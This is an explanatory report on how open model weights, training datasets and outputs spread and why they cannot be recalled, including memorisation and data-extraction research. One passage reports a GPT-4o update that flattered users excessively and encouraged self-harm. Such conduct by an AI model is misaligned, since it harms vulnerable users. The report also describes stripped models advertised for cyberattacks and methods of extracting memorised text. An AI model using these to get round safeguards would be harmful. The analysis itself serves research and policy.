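# Controlling the flow of training data and model outputs from open AI systems: technical and legal means

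## What open AI systems release and where it can flow

The developer of an open AI system publishes the trained model, and sometimes the material used to train it, for anyone to download. A closed system stays on its developer's computers, and the public can use it only through a website, an app or a paid connection. Developers typically publish open models on Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can upload and download files. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025.

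People who download a model can copy, alter and share it. They can sometimes get it to reproduce private or copyrighted text from its training data, and nobody else sees what they produce with it. Engineers and lawmakers have several ways to limit or trace the spread of models, training data and outputs. How well each one works depends largely on what the developer released and how early the method is applied.

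### Training data, weights and outputs

Training data is the text, images, audio and other material from which a developer builds a model. Language models handle text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over enormous collections of text. The first version of Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on its successor.

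Those internal numbers are called weights, or parameters. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, explains in a 2024 report that their values determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model using standard software. The weights do not contain the training documents as files, but a model can store particular passages closely enough to repeat them. Researchers call this storage memorisation, and getting the model to reproduce the passages is called extraction.

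Developers can change a model's weights after the first training. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, for example on legal texts or on a language that the original data covered poorly. Other techniques need no new data. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model takes up less memory, pruning removes weights, and merging combines several models into one. A model changed in any of these ways is a derivative model. NTIA notes that such changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a prominent open model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

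Outputs are the text, program code, images or sound that a model produces when someone runs it. In a commercial service, other components also shape them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as the whole hidden procedure behind a text box, which may include pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing. A developer who publishes weights publishes only the core of such a system. In November 2026, the French company Mistral opened the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. It warned users that the download does not include the safeguards on Mistral's own service and that teams hosting the model have to build their own, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

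### From closed service to open source

Developers can choose how much access to give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment of AI risks, lists seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. Four broad options cover most of what matters for data flow.

In a closed service, the developer runs the model and users send it requests, either by hand or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send them. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example. On 3 December 2026 it had the highest score among closed models in an ongoing comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The developer keeps control of the system and can update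 safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole service down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Under gated access, the developer gives files only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or get approval. Meta gates its Llama models this way, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads, found that gated models made up over 3.6% of the total. A developer can restrict access much further by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or by releasing a model in stages and watching for problems before giving more people access.

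An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes even when quantised to 4 bits (IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Few people who download it will be able to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap between release and usable access, and calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, about a seventh the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, needed at least $200,000 worth of processors, before the cost of servers.

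An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for "sufficiently detailed information" about the data. Apertus 1.5 is a current example. Xu and colleagues published the weights of its two versions, the training code and the data-preparation pipelines under a permissive licence, along with a list that identifies every dataset by version. Users download the weights through a gate that records their assent to an acceptable-use policy, so an open-source release can also be gated.

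Many people call open-weight models "open source", a usage that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues overstates how transparent most releases are. The available figures support this. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that over 79% of downloads in 2022 went to models whose developers disclosed their training data, compared with 39% in 2025. Because these figures count downloads rather than models, a few very popular releases could account for much of the fall. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A novelist who wants to know whether a popular open-weight model was trained on her books will usually have no list to check.

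### Four flows

Users of published datasets train models on them, mix them with other material and often publish the mixture. The Apertus team, for example, drew on openly available collections and released their fine-tuning mixture as a single dataset, with each component under its original licence. Xu and colleagues found that many permissively licensed image collections are only lists of web addresses, so each new user downloads the pictures from the original sites. A site owner who takes a picture down can therefore stop later users of the list from downloading it there, but this doesn't affect those who already have the file.

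Releasing a model's weights can also release training data, even if the developer publishes no dataset, because the weights may contain passages that users can extract. People who run the model on their own machines can try to extract them as many times as they like without a provider monitoring their attempts.

Weights spread as copies and as derivative models. Mistral released its earlier model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass files directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. Each recipient can then fine-tune, quantise or merge the model and publish the result under a new name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. In principle they also inherit any training text the model has memorised, because that text is stored in the weights, although changes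 to the weights may degrade it.

Outputs reach the public as articles, pictures and code, often without any sign of their origin. They are also used to train other models. This is called distillation, and it lets a small model reproduce much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. It can also happen unintentionally. The Apertus 1.5 models sometimes produce text saying that another company made them, which their predecessors did not do. Xu and colleagues checked the data they had used in the later stages of training and found no other provider's identity in it. They suspect that the cause is machine-written text in their web data or the published reasoning of other models that they had included, but they have not proved either. If they are right, the outputs of other companies' models passed through public collections into the weights of Apertus, which anyone can now copy.

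### Three moments of control

Before release, the developer can decide what goes into the model. The Apertus team left out restrictively licensed material and removed personally identifiable information before training. Moonshot AI withheld cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful to attackers. On one of the company's own cybersecurity tests, the released version solved 81% of problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the omission had a modest effect. A rival model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test in results that IT之家 reprints, so people can still get the capability elsewhere when one developer withholds data.

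The developer chooses a distribution channel and sets conditions, such as gated access, a licence or a staged release. Hosting platforms also shape distribution, because they decide which files to host and who can access them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats identity checks and usage monitoring, by platforms and by companies that deploy the model, as the main safeguards left once the developer no longer controls access to it. Any platform or person that reposts the files becomes a new distributor and may drop the original conditions.

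After release, the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies that others hold, whereas a closed provider keeps control of its model. The remaining means of controlling an open model are slower and more indirect. A host can carry out a takedown, which means removing a file at the request of a rights holder, the publisher or an authority. Investigators can look for a model fingerprint, a property that shows which model a copy descends from, or for an output watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in generated text or images. Courts and regulators can act against people they can identify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from the big platforms deters many casual users, but motivated ones find copies elsewhere. Control is somewhat easier for very large models. NTIA observes that their users more often rely on commercial data centres, and authorities can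 issue orders to the operators of those centres.

Restrictions are therefore not equally effective at the three moments. NTIA concluded in 2024 that any restriction on the availability of weights will work best on models that have not yet spread widely, and the later developments described above do not weaken that conclusion.

### Who wants control, and what openness gives in return

People whose personal details appear in training data want them removed, or at least want models not to repeat them. The Apertus project runs a channel for such requests. Authors, publishers and website owners want a say in whether anyone trains on their work. Website owners can post machine-readable opt-outs that ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to skip their sites. The Apertus team applies these opt-outs even to pages collected before the owner objected.

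Developers have commercial reasons to control how their models are used. Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Governments worry that open models will be used for weapons, for crime or by foreign armies. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

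These wishes sometimes conflict. Publishing a dataset helps a rights holder, who can search it for her work, but makes things worse for a person whose home address appears in it.

Openness makes independent research possible. Researchers who have a model's weights can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token and can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas a closed service may change without notice. Outside testers can also find faults, though Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) note in *Democratising AI* that this hope assumes more eyes will find more flaws. The Apertus release offers some support. A month before publication, 15 organisations examined the weights and found problems that the team's own tests had missed, including a faulty setting that let the larger model make up the results of tools it had called. But these organisations were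 selected for early access, so their work supports staged release as much as full publication.

Open models also compete with closed ones. In Raschka's comparison, most leading open-weight models matched, on release, closed models that had come out two to six months earlier; for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 64 days. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on a common index, at 60% of the price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models shifted with their relative price and ability, which is consistent with customers treating them as substitutes.

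Privacy is the benefit most closely tied to the problem of control, because the developer cannot see how people use a model they run themselves. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient records or account data to the developer, and a fraudster's requests stay hidden in the same way. Only well-funded organisations can run the largest models on their own machines, and those who rent servers instead must trust the company that owns them. Smaller models run on a personal computer.

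## Why published weights and datasets cannot be recalled

Every download of a model or dataset makes a complete copy. If the publisher deletes the original, the copies keep working, because a computer can run a model without contacting whoever published it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, therefore called open release irreversible, with no "undo" function if serious harm follows. They also pointed out that a publisher can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

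### The path of a released file

When someone downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the platform adds to its download count and, if the model is gated, shares the person's contact details with the company that uploaded it. From the first download, the company can no longer track the file, because it is on a computer the company cannot access. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025), the company also loses the ability to limit requests, control access, monitor use and, often, trace an attack back to the model. After that, it learns only what others choose to make public.

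The stranger may then mirror the file by uploading an unchanged copy to another account or site. People do this to speed up downloads, for example, or to keep a copy in case the original disappears. Exact copies are fairly easy to recognise. A host can search its own storage for a banned file by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one bit of a file changes its hash.

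Peer-to-peer sharing, as in Mistral's BitTorrent release of Mixtral, leaves no central copy to delete. The file remains available as long as the participants together hold every piece of it. Some developers now want to distribute models this way routinely. The developers of Noema Atlas, a peer-to-peer network for model weights, built it because they were concerned that a government might order a central host to restrict certain models, according to AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas*.

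Other recipients alter the weights. Quantising them produces a smaller file that more people can afford to run. The file also has a new hash, so a search for exact copies misses it. Volunteers do this on a large scale. Hugging Face's report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks the community account Unsloth, which publishes quantised builds of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform.

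Many people who fine-tune a model publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that users load together with the original weights. If the host removes the original weights, new users can no longer download them there, but anyone who already has a copy can still use every adapter made for them.

In the simplest form of merging, software averages two models of the same structure weight by weight. If a weight has the value *a* in the first model and *b* in the second, the merged model gets *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first model's share. The merged model differs from both originals, and it keeps the first model's contribution even if the publisher withdraws that model.

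Finally, someone uploads the altered model under a new name. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent in a tag, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, uses this tag to count derivatives. If the uploader leaves it blank, the model is not counted as a derivative, and finding its parent requires the technical methods used to trace copied models. Others can then modify the altered model again. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times.

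### How many copies there are

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. By the end of November the total had passed 3 million.

Hugging Face's August report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 180 to 210 new ones a day. Its next report put the number above 170,000, roughly consistent with that rate, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. The company's figure may include models on other platforms, or models whose uploaders did not declare that they were based on Qwen.

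Download figures are harder to interpret. Rai reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, compared with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* found only 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models in the five years to August 2025. Mozilla put all Qwen downloads on Hugging Face up to March 2026 at 942 million, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Either Qwen's downloads multiplied within months or the figures measure different things.

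Download counts can also exceed the number of people who downloaded a model, because automated systems often fetch the same model repeatedly and uploaders can inflate the number. In spring 2026 someone copied the description of Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and attached software that stole passwords and other data from Windows computers. The fake recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before Hugging Face disabled it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) notes a suspicion that the fake's makers had inflated much of that number to win users' trust.

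The distribution of downloads matters more for recall than the totals do. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. The models people copy most are therefore mostly small enough to store on a laptop or share through an emailed link.

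Derivatives also cross borders. According to the same article, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or converted versions of Chinese models. A Chinese developer who wanted to withdraw one of the originals would have to persuade companies in another legal system to withdraw their versions too.

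### Files that outlived their withdrawal

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA models within about a week. On 24 February 2023 it announced that researchers could apply for the weights for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of them on the forum 4chan. Later that month Meta sent a copyright takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub against a project that helped people download the weights, although it is disputed whether copyright protects weights. GitHub removed the project, but the notice could not affect the torrent. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had already published llama.cpp, which could run a quantised LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. The leak had left Meta with little secrecy to protect, but it is hard to know how much this influenced the decision.

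Withdrawn datasets also stay in use. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of celebrities and other people that Microsoft gathered from the web) and DukeMTMC (surveillance footage from Duke University), went offline in 2019 after criticism, but researchers kept using both. Copies still circulated, and other teams had made derivative datasets with their own names and download pages, such as DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for training software to recognise the same person on different cameras. People who download a derivative may not know that its source was withdrawn.

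In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web addresses of images, with captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that he suspected 3,226 entries of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION took the dataset offline, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned edition, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists supplied by child-protection organisations.

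LAION-5B was only a list of image addresses, so withdrawing it did not delete the images that users had already saved. LAION suggested that holders of the old list compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one left out, but nobody could enforce this. Cleaning the list also did not change the models already trained on the images.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, was one of these models. Thiel had recommended that hosts stop distributing versions of it that lacked safety measures, where feasible. In late August 2024 the American company Runway, which had published the model in 2022, deleted its Hugging Face page, the model's main address, without a public explanation. Volunteers soon posted an identical copy on the same platform under another account, stating that they had no connection with Runway. Programs that fetched the model from the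 old address failed until someone changed a line of code.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. Most of these models depicted female celebrities, and people used them to make sexual images without consent. Civitai gave uploaders short notice, and before the deletion its users began copying the models elsewhere with software that could upload them in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model".

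The archivists also built a website that linked to a copy of a deleted model when a visitor entered its name, old address or hash. Users could therefore find forbidden files with the hashes that hosts usually use to detect them. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. When another publication sent it the addresses of models of this kind, it removed some and left others, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

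In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had stripped of safety training and advertised for cyberattacks. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available to users who accepted a page of conditions. Other accounts offered similar models for the same purpose, so removing one file did not stop people from getting a model with similar capabilities.

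### The closed alternative

A developer who keeps the weights can reverse a bad release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers. Users did not have to install anything and had no copy of the faulty version to keep. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year, which was getting more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

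Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who depend on it. On 12 June 2026 a US export order required Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, and businesses lost the model without notice. The ban was brief, but Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cited it as a reason to prefer open models, which nobody can switch off on a user's own machine. He has a point, and the protection he describes comes from the same irreversibility that worries Seger and colleagues.

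### What a takedown still achieves

Takedowns do reduce casual use. The 5,000 models that 404 Media found are about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted. The real proportion of survivors is probably higher, since others may well have survived on sites that its reporter did not search, but even the surviving copies became harder to find. Searching for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face returned nothing, so visitors had to know that the archive site existed. GitHub told NTIA, in comments for the agency's 2024 report on open weights, that most material on the internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms help people discover it. Because downloads are heavily concentrated on a small share of models, removing a popular model from its usual address probably reduces use more than one would expect from the number of surviving copies.

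After a takedown, users also lose the documentation, the discussion page and any future corrections from the publisher, and other programs can no longer fetch the model automatically. Volunteers can restore much of this in a few days if the model is popular and small, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is harder for a model with trillions of parameters, because most of its users depend on a commercial data centre to run it.

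Law-abiding organisations may also respond to a withdrawal even when nothing compels them. After the LLaMA leak, the researchers who built Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain the original separately and add the two together. This respected Meta's terms, although someone with a leaked copy could do the addition just as easily. A company that trains image models now has a clear reason to use Re-LAION-5B instead of the older list, since holding the old images could expose it to prosecution.

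The response is weaker when the publisher explains little. A researcher who finds a dead page cannot tell whether the publisher withdrew the dataset for ethical reasons or stopped paying for the server. Runway's users faced the same uncertainty because the company gave no explanation. Leaving a notice at the old address that gives the reason and lists the known derivatives would take almost no effort and would reach some of the people whom deletion alone does not.

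How far a release can be undone also depends largely on how early the publisher acts and how many people have downloaded it. Nobody can retrieve a model with millions of downloads, but most models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200. If one of those turns out to contain medical records and its publisher gated it, the publisher has a list of recipients and can ask them to delete the file. That could come close to a real recall if the recipients are honest and none of them has already passed the file on.

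## How training data leaks out of open models

After a publisher withdraws a dataset, models already trained on it may still hold passages of the text. Extracting a long, unusual passage from a model proves that the model memorised it, because the text could not have come from anywhere else. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorise it, because a different prompt might have worked.

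Training mostly adjusts a model's weights to capture general patterns of grammar, fact and style. But the model also memorises some passages, giving nearly all its probability at each step to the token that comes next. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some passages and not others. Larger models memorise more, and so do models whose training data repeats the same text many times.

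### How researchers measure it

The standard test starts with 100 tokens of a text, or about 75 words. The researcher splits them into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50 tokens, gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with exactly the suffix. In the older form of the test the answer is yes or no. But most people run language models with some randomness, so the same prompt may produce the suffix once and something else the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore use a probability. They write it *p_z*, where *z* is the passage of 100 tokens:

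*p_z* = P(token 51 | tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1 to 51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1 to 99)

Each factor is the probability that the model picks the right next token, given everything before it. Their product is the probability that it gets all fifty right.

*p_z* is the product of fifty token probabilities, so it can be small even when each of them is high. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, *p_z* is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%, and the exact suffix would appear about once in 200 attempts. At 50% per token, it would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts. Ordinary prose usually has several reasonable next words at each point, so even a fluent model rarely gives one token after another a probability of 90%. When it does, it has most likely memorised the passage.

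Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *p_z* is at least 0.1%, which means that the model would produce the suffix at least about once in 1,000 attempts. To reach this threshold, the model must give the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 87%. Anyone who has the weights can calculate *p_z* without making those attempts, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the fifty suffix tokens. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 30B had a *p_z* of about 35%, so a user would need fewer than three attempts on average.

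Two negative controls tested the threshold by applying the same procedure to text that the model could not have memorised. One used Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole books in copyright. On Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 passed the threshold in only four small parts of the book. All were famous quotations that had probably appeared elsewhere in its training data, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The other control ran Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of these, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only some popular quotations and boilerplate such as the copyright notice passed. The next most likely of about 62,000 passages fell about 13 orders of magnitude short of the threshold.

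The threshold is therefore strict, and Cooper and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. The same group later found that a systematic search for the model's most probable continuation can often recover a passage with a *p_z* of 0.1% almost word for word in one attempt, rather than the thousand one might expect.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and the developers of the Pythia models are known to have used in training. They picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 to include books by authors who were suing Meta, very popular titles and obscure ones. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. From these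 passages they calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose *p_z* reaches a chosen threshold.

Memorisation varied widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had also memorised far more of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* than of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The table gives the coverage of both books at three thresholds.

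| Model | Book | *p_z* at least 1% | *p_z* at least 10% | *p_z* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

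Most models had memorised little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. All the largest models had heavily memorised another group, mostly very popular books. Some books fell in between, such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The researchers detected memorisation of about 12.5% of it in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so a short prompt can miss a great deal of memorised text.

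Models of similar size also memorised different amounts of the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B covered about 6% and DeepSeek V1 67B about 4%. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Developers' training choices evidently matter, so size alone does not predict how much of a given book a model holds. Because the researchers hand-picked half of the sample, it is not a sound basis for estimating how many of the books in Books3 a model has memorised.

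High coverage does not mean that someone could extract a whole book in one piece, because each test starts from 50 tokens of the real text. Cooper and colleagues tried to do this with *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model only the first few words of the first chapter and let it continue from its own output, using a decoding method that gives the same result every time. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they then supplied the next chapter heading. This produced almost the entire 304-page novel. The output scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in formatting, such as spacing and italics.

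They describe this as an extreme case and doubt that many people would pirate a book this way when easier methods exist. That seems right for a bestseller, but the argument doesn't apply to a private letter or medical record in the training data, because no pirate site offers it. However, private documents are rarely copied hundreds of times across the web, as passages from bestsellers are, and the book study does not measure how often models memorise text that occurs once.

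### The dispute over fine-tuned models

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They reported that, when given summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors. The longest verbatim passages ran to over 460 words.

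Cooper, the book study's lead author, published a rebuttal in September, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). He explains that plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs had contacted him because they wanted to cite the paper in court. He accepts that the long passages are genuine extractions but considers the headline percentages invalid.

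Those percentages count a word of the book as reproduced if any output contains it within a run of at least five matching words. Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because someone can write a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having read the book. Liu and colleagues also generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, so they searched about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which made coincidental matches more likely. Cooper found that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was 20–51% even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to expand.

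He also argues that the prompts contained part of the answer. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt and kept the characters and the order of events. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh, a model can easily write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised anything. Liu and colleagues discarded matches that repeated five consecutive words of the prompt, but this does not catch prompt words that the model has rearranged.

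His third objection is that they ran no negative control on books published after the models' training, so nobody could tell how much of the coverage was false. In one control they did run, fine-tuning on machine-written stories should have revealed very little, yet GPT-4o scored 19.4% on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, compared with 6.3% before any fine-tuning.

The current version of the paper differs from the one Cooper describes and adds evidence on all three points. Liu and colleagues now break coverage down by length of match. When they fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. By that measure, the models reproduced about 3% of the average book in long passages. Liu and colleagues also compared books with outputs generated for unrelated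 books, where there was nothing to extract, and found average coverage of 11.1%. That is about a quarter of one of their two main averages and a third of the other.

To check whether the prompts leaked text, they compared each summary's overlap with its excerpt to the length of the longest verbatim match. Across 73,170 cases, they found almost no correlation. This suggests that leaks don't explain the long matches, but it is weak evidence about the short ones, which make up most of the coverage. Neither test replaces the control that Cooper asked for.

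Cooper is therefore right that the headline figure should not be read as the share of a book that a model has memorised. Liu and colleagues are right that fine-tuning can bring out long memorised passages, sometimes on a large scale. For GPT-4o, runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*. Cost also matters when judging the practical risk. Cooper estimates that the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, and a user would need the book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

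The paper's most useful experiment on open models concerns Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the base version, which only continues text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. Coverage was 92% in the base version but between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-following version, close to what chance would produce. Fine-tuning the instruction-following version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These figures use the disputed measure, but chance matches can hardly account for differences this large. Training a model to behave like an assistant seems to hide memorised text without deleting it. Nobody has to fine-tune Llama to recover the text, because the base version is available for download.

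### Data from the later stages of training

Developers train a model on books in the first and longest stage of training. They then train it on smaller, carefully prepared collections of questions with example answers and of problems for reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for correct solutions. These collections are expensive to make and can give a developer an advantage over its rivals. Collections built from conversations with users may also contain private information.

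In October 2025, Barbero, Gu and colleagues reported in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that data from the later stages of training can also be recovered. To check outputs against this data, they used models whose developers had published it. For question-and-answer data they chose OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which had 939,000 training examples at this stage. For reinforcement learning they chose Open-Reasoner-Zero, which is built on Qwen 2.5. The researchers prompted the models only with the formatting that developers put around a conversation, which first appears in these later stages, and collected up to a million outputs.

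Comparing texts character by character can miss leaked training data. One common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1 to give a similarity score. Developers often treat a score above 0.9 as memorisation. OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data with the same answer and worked solution but different wrong options. The two versions scored only about 0.7, so the output would not have counted as memorised under this rule.

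Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two questions scored 0.986 on this measure. With a threshold of 0.95, they estimated that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the recoverable data. The embedding measure is more sensible for someone who wants to reuse the training data, since a maths problem with different wrong options is just as useful for training.

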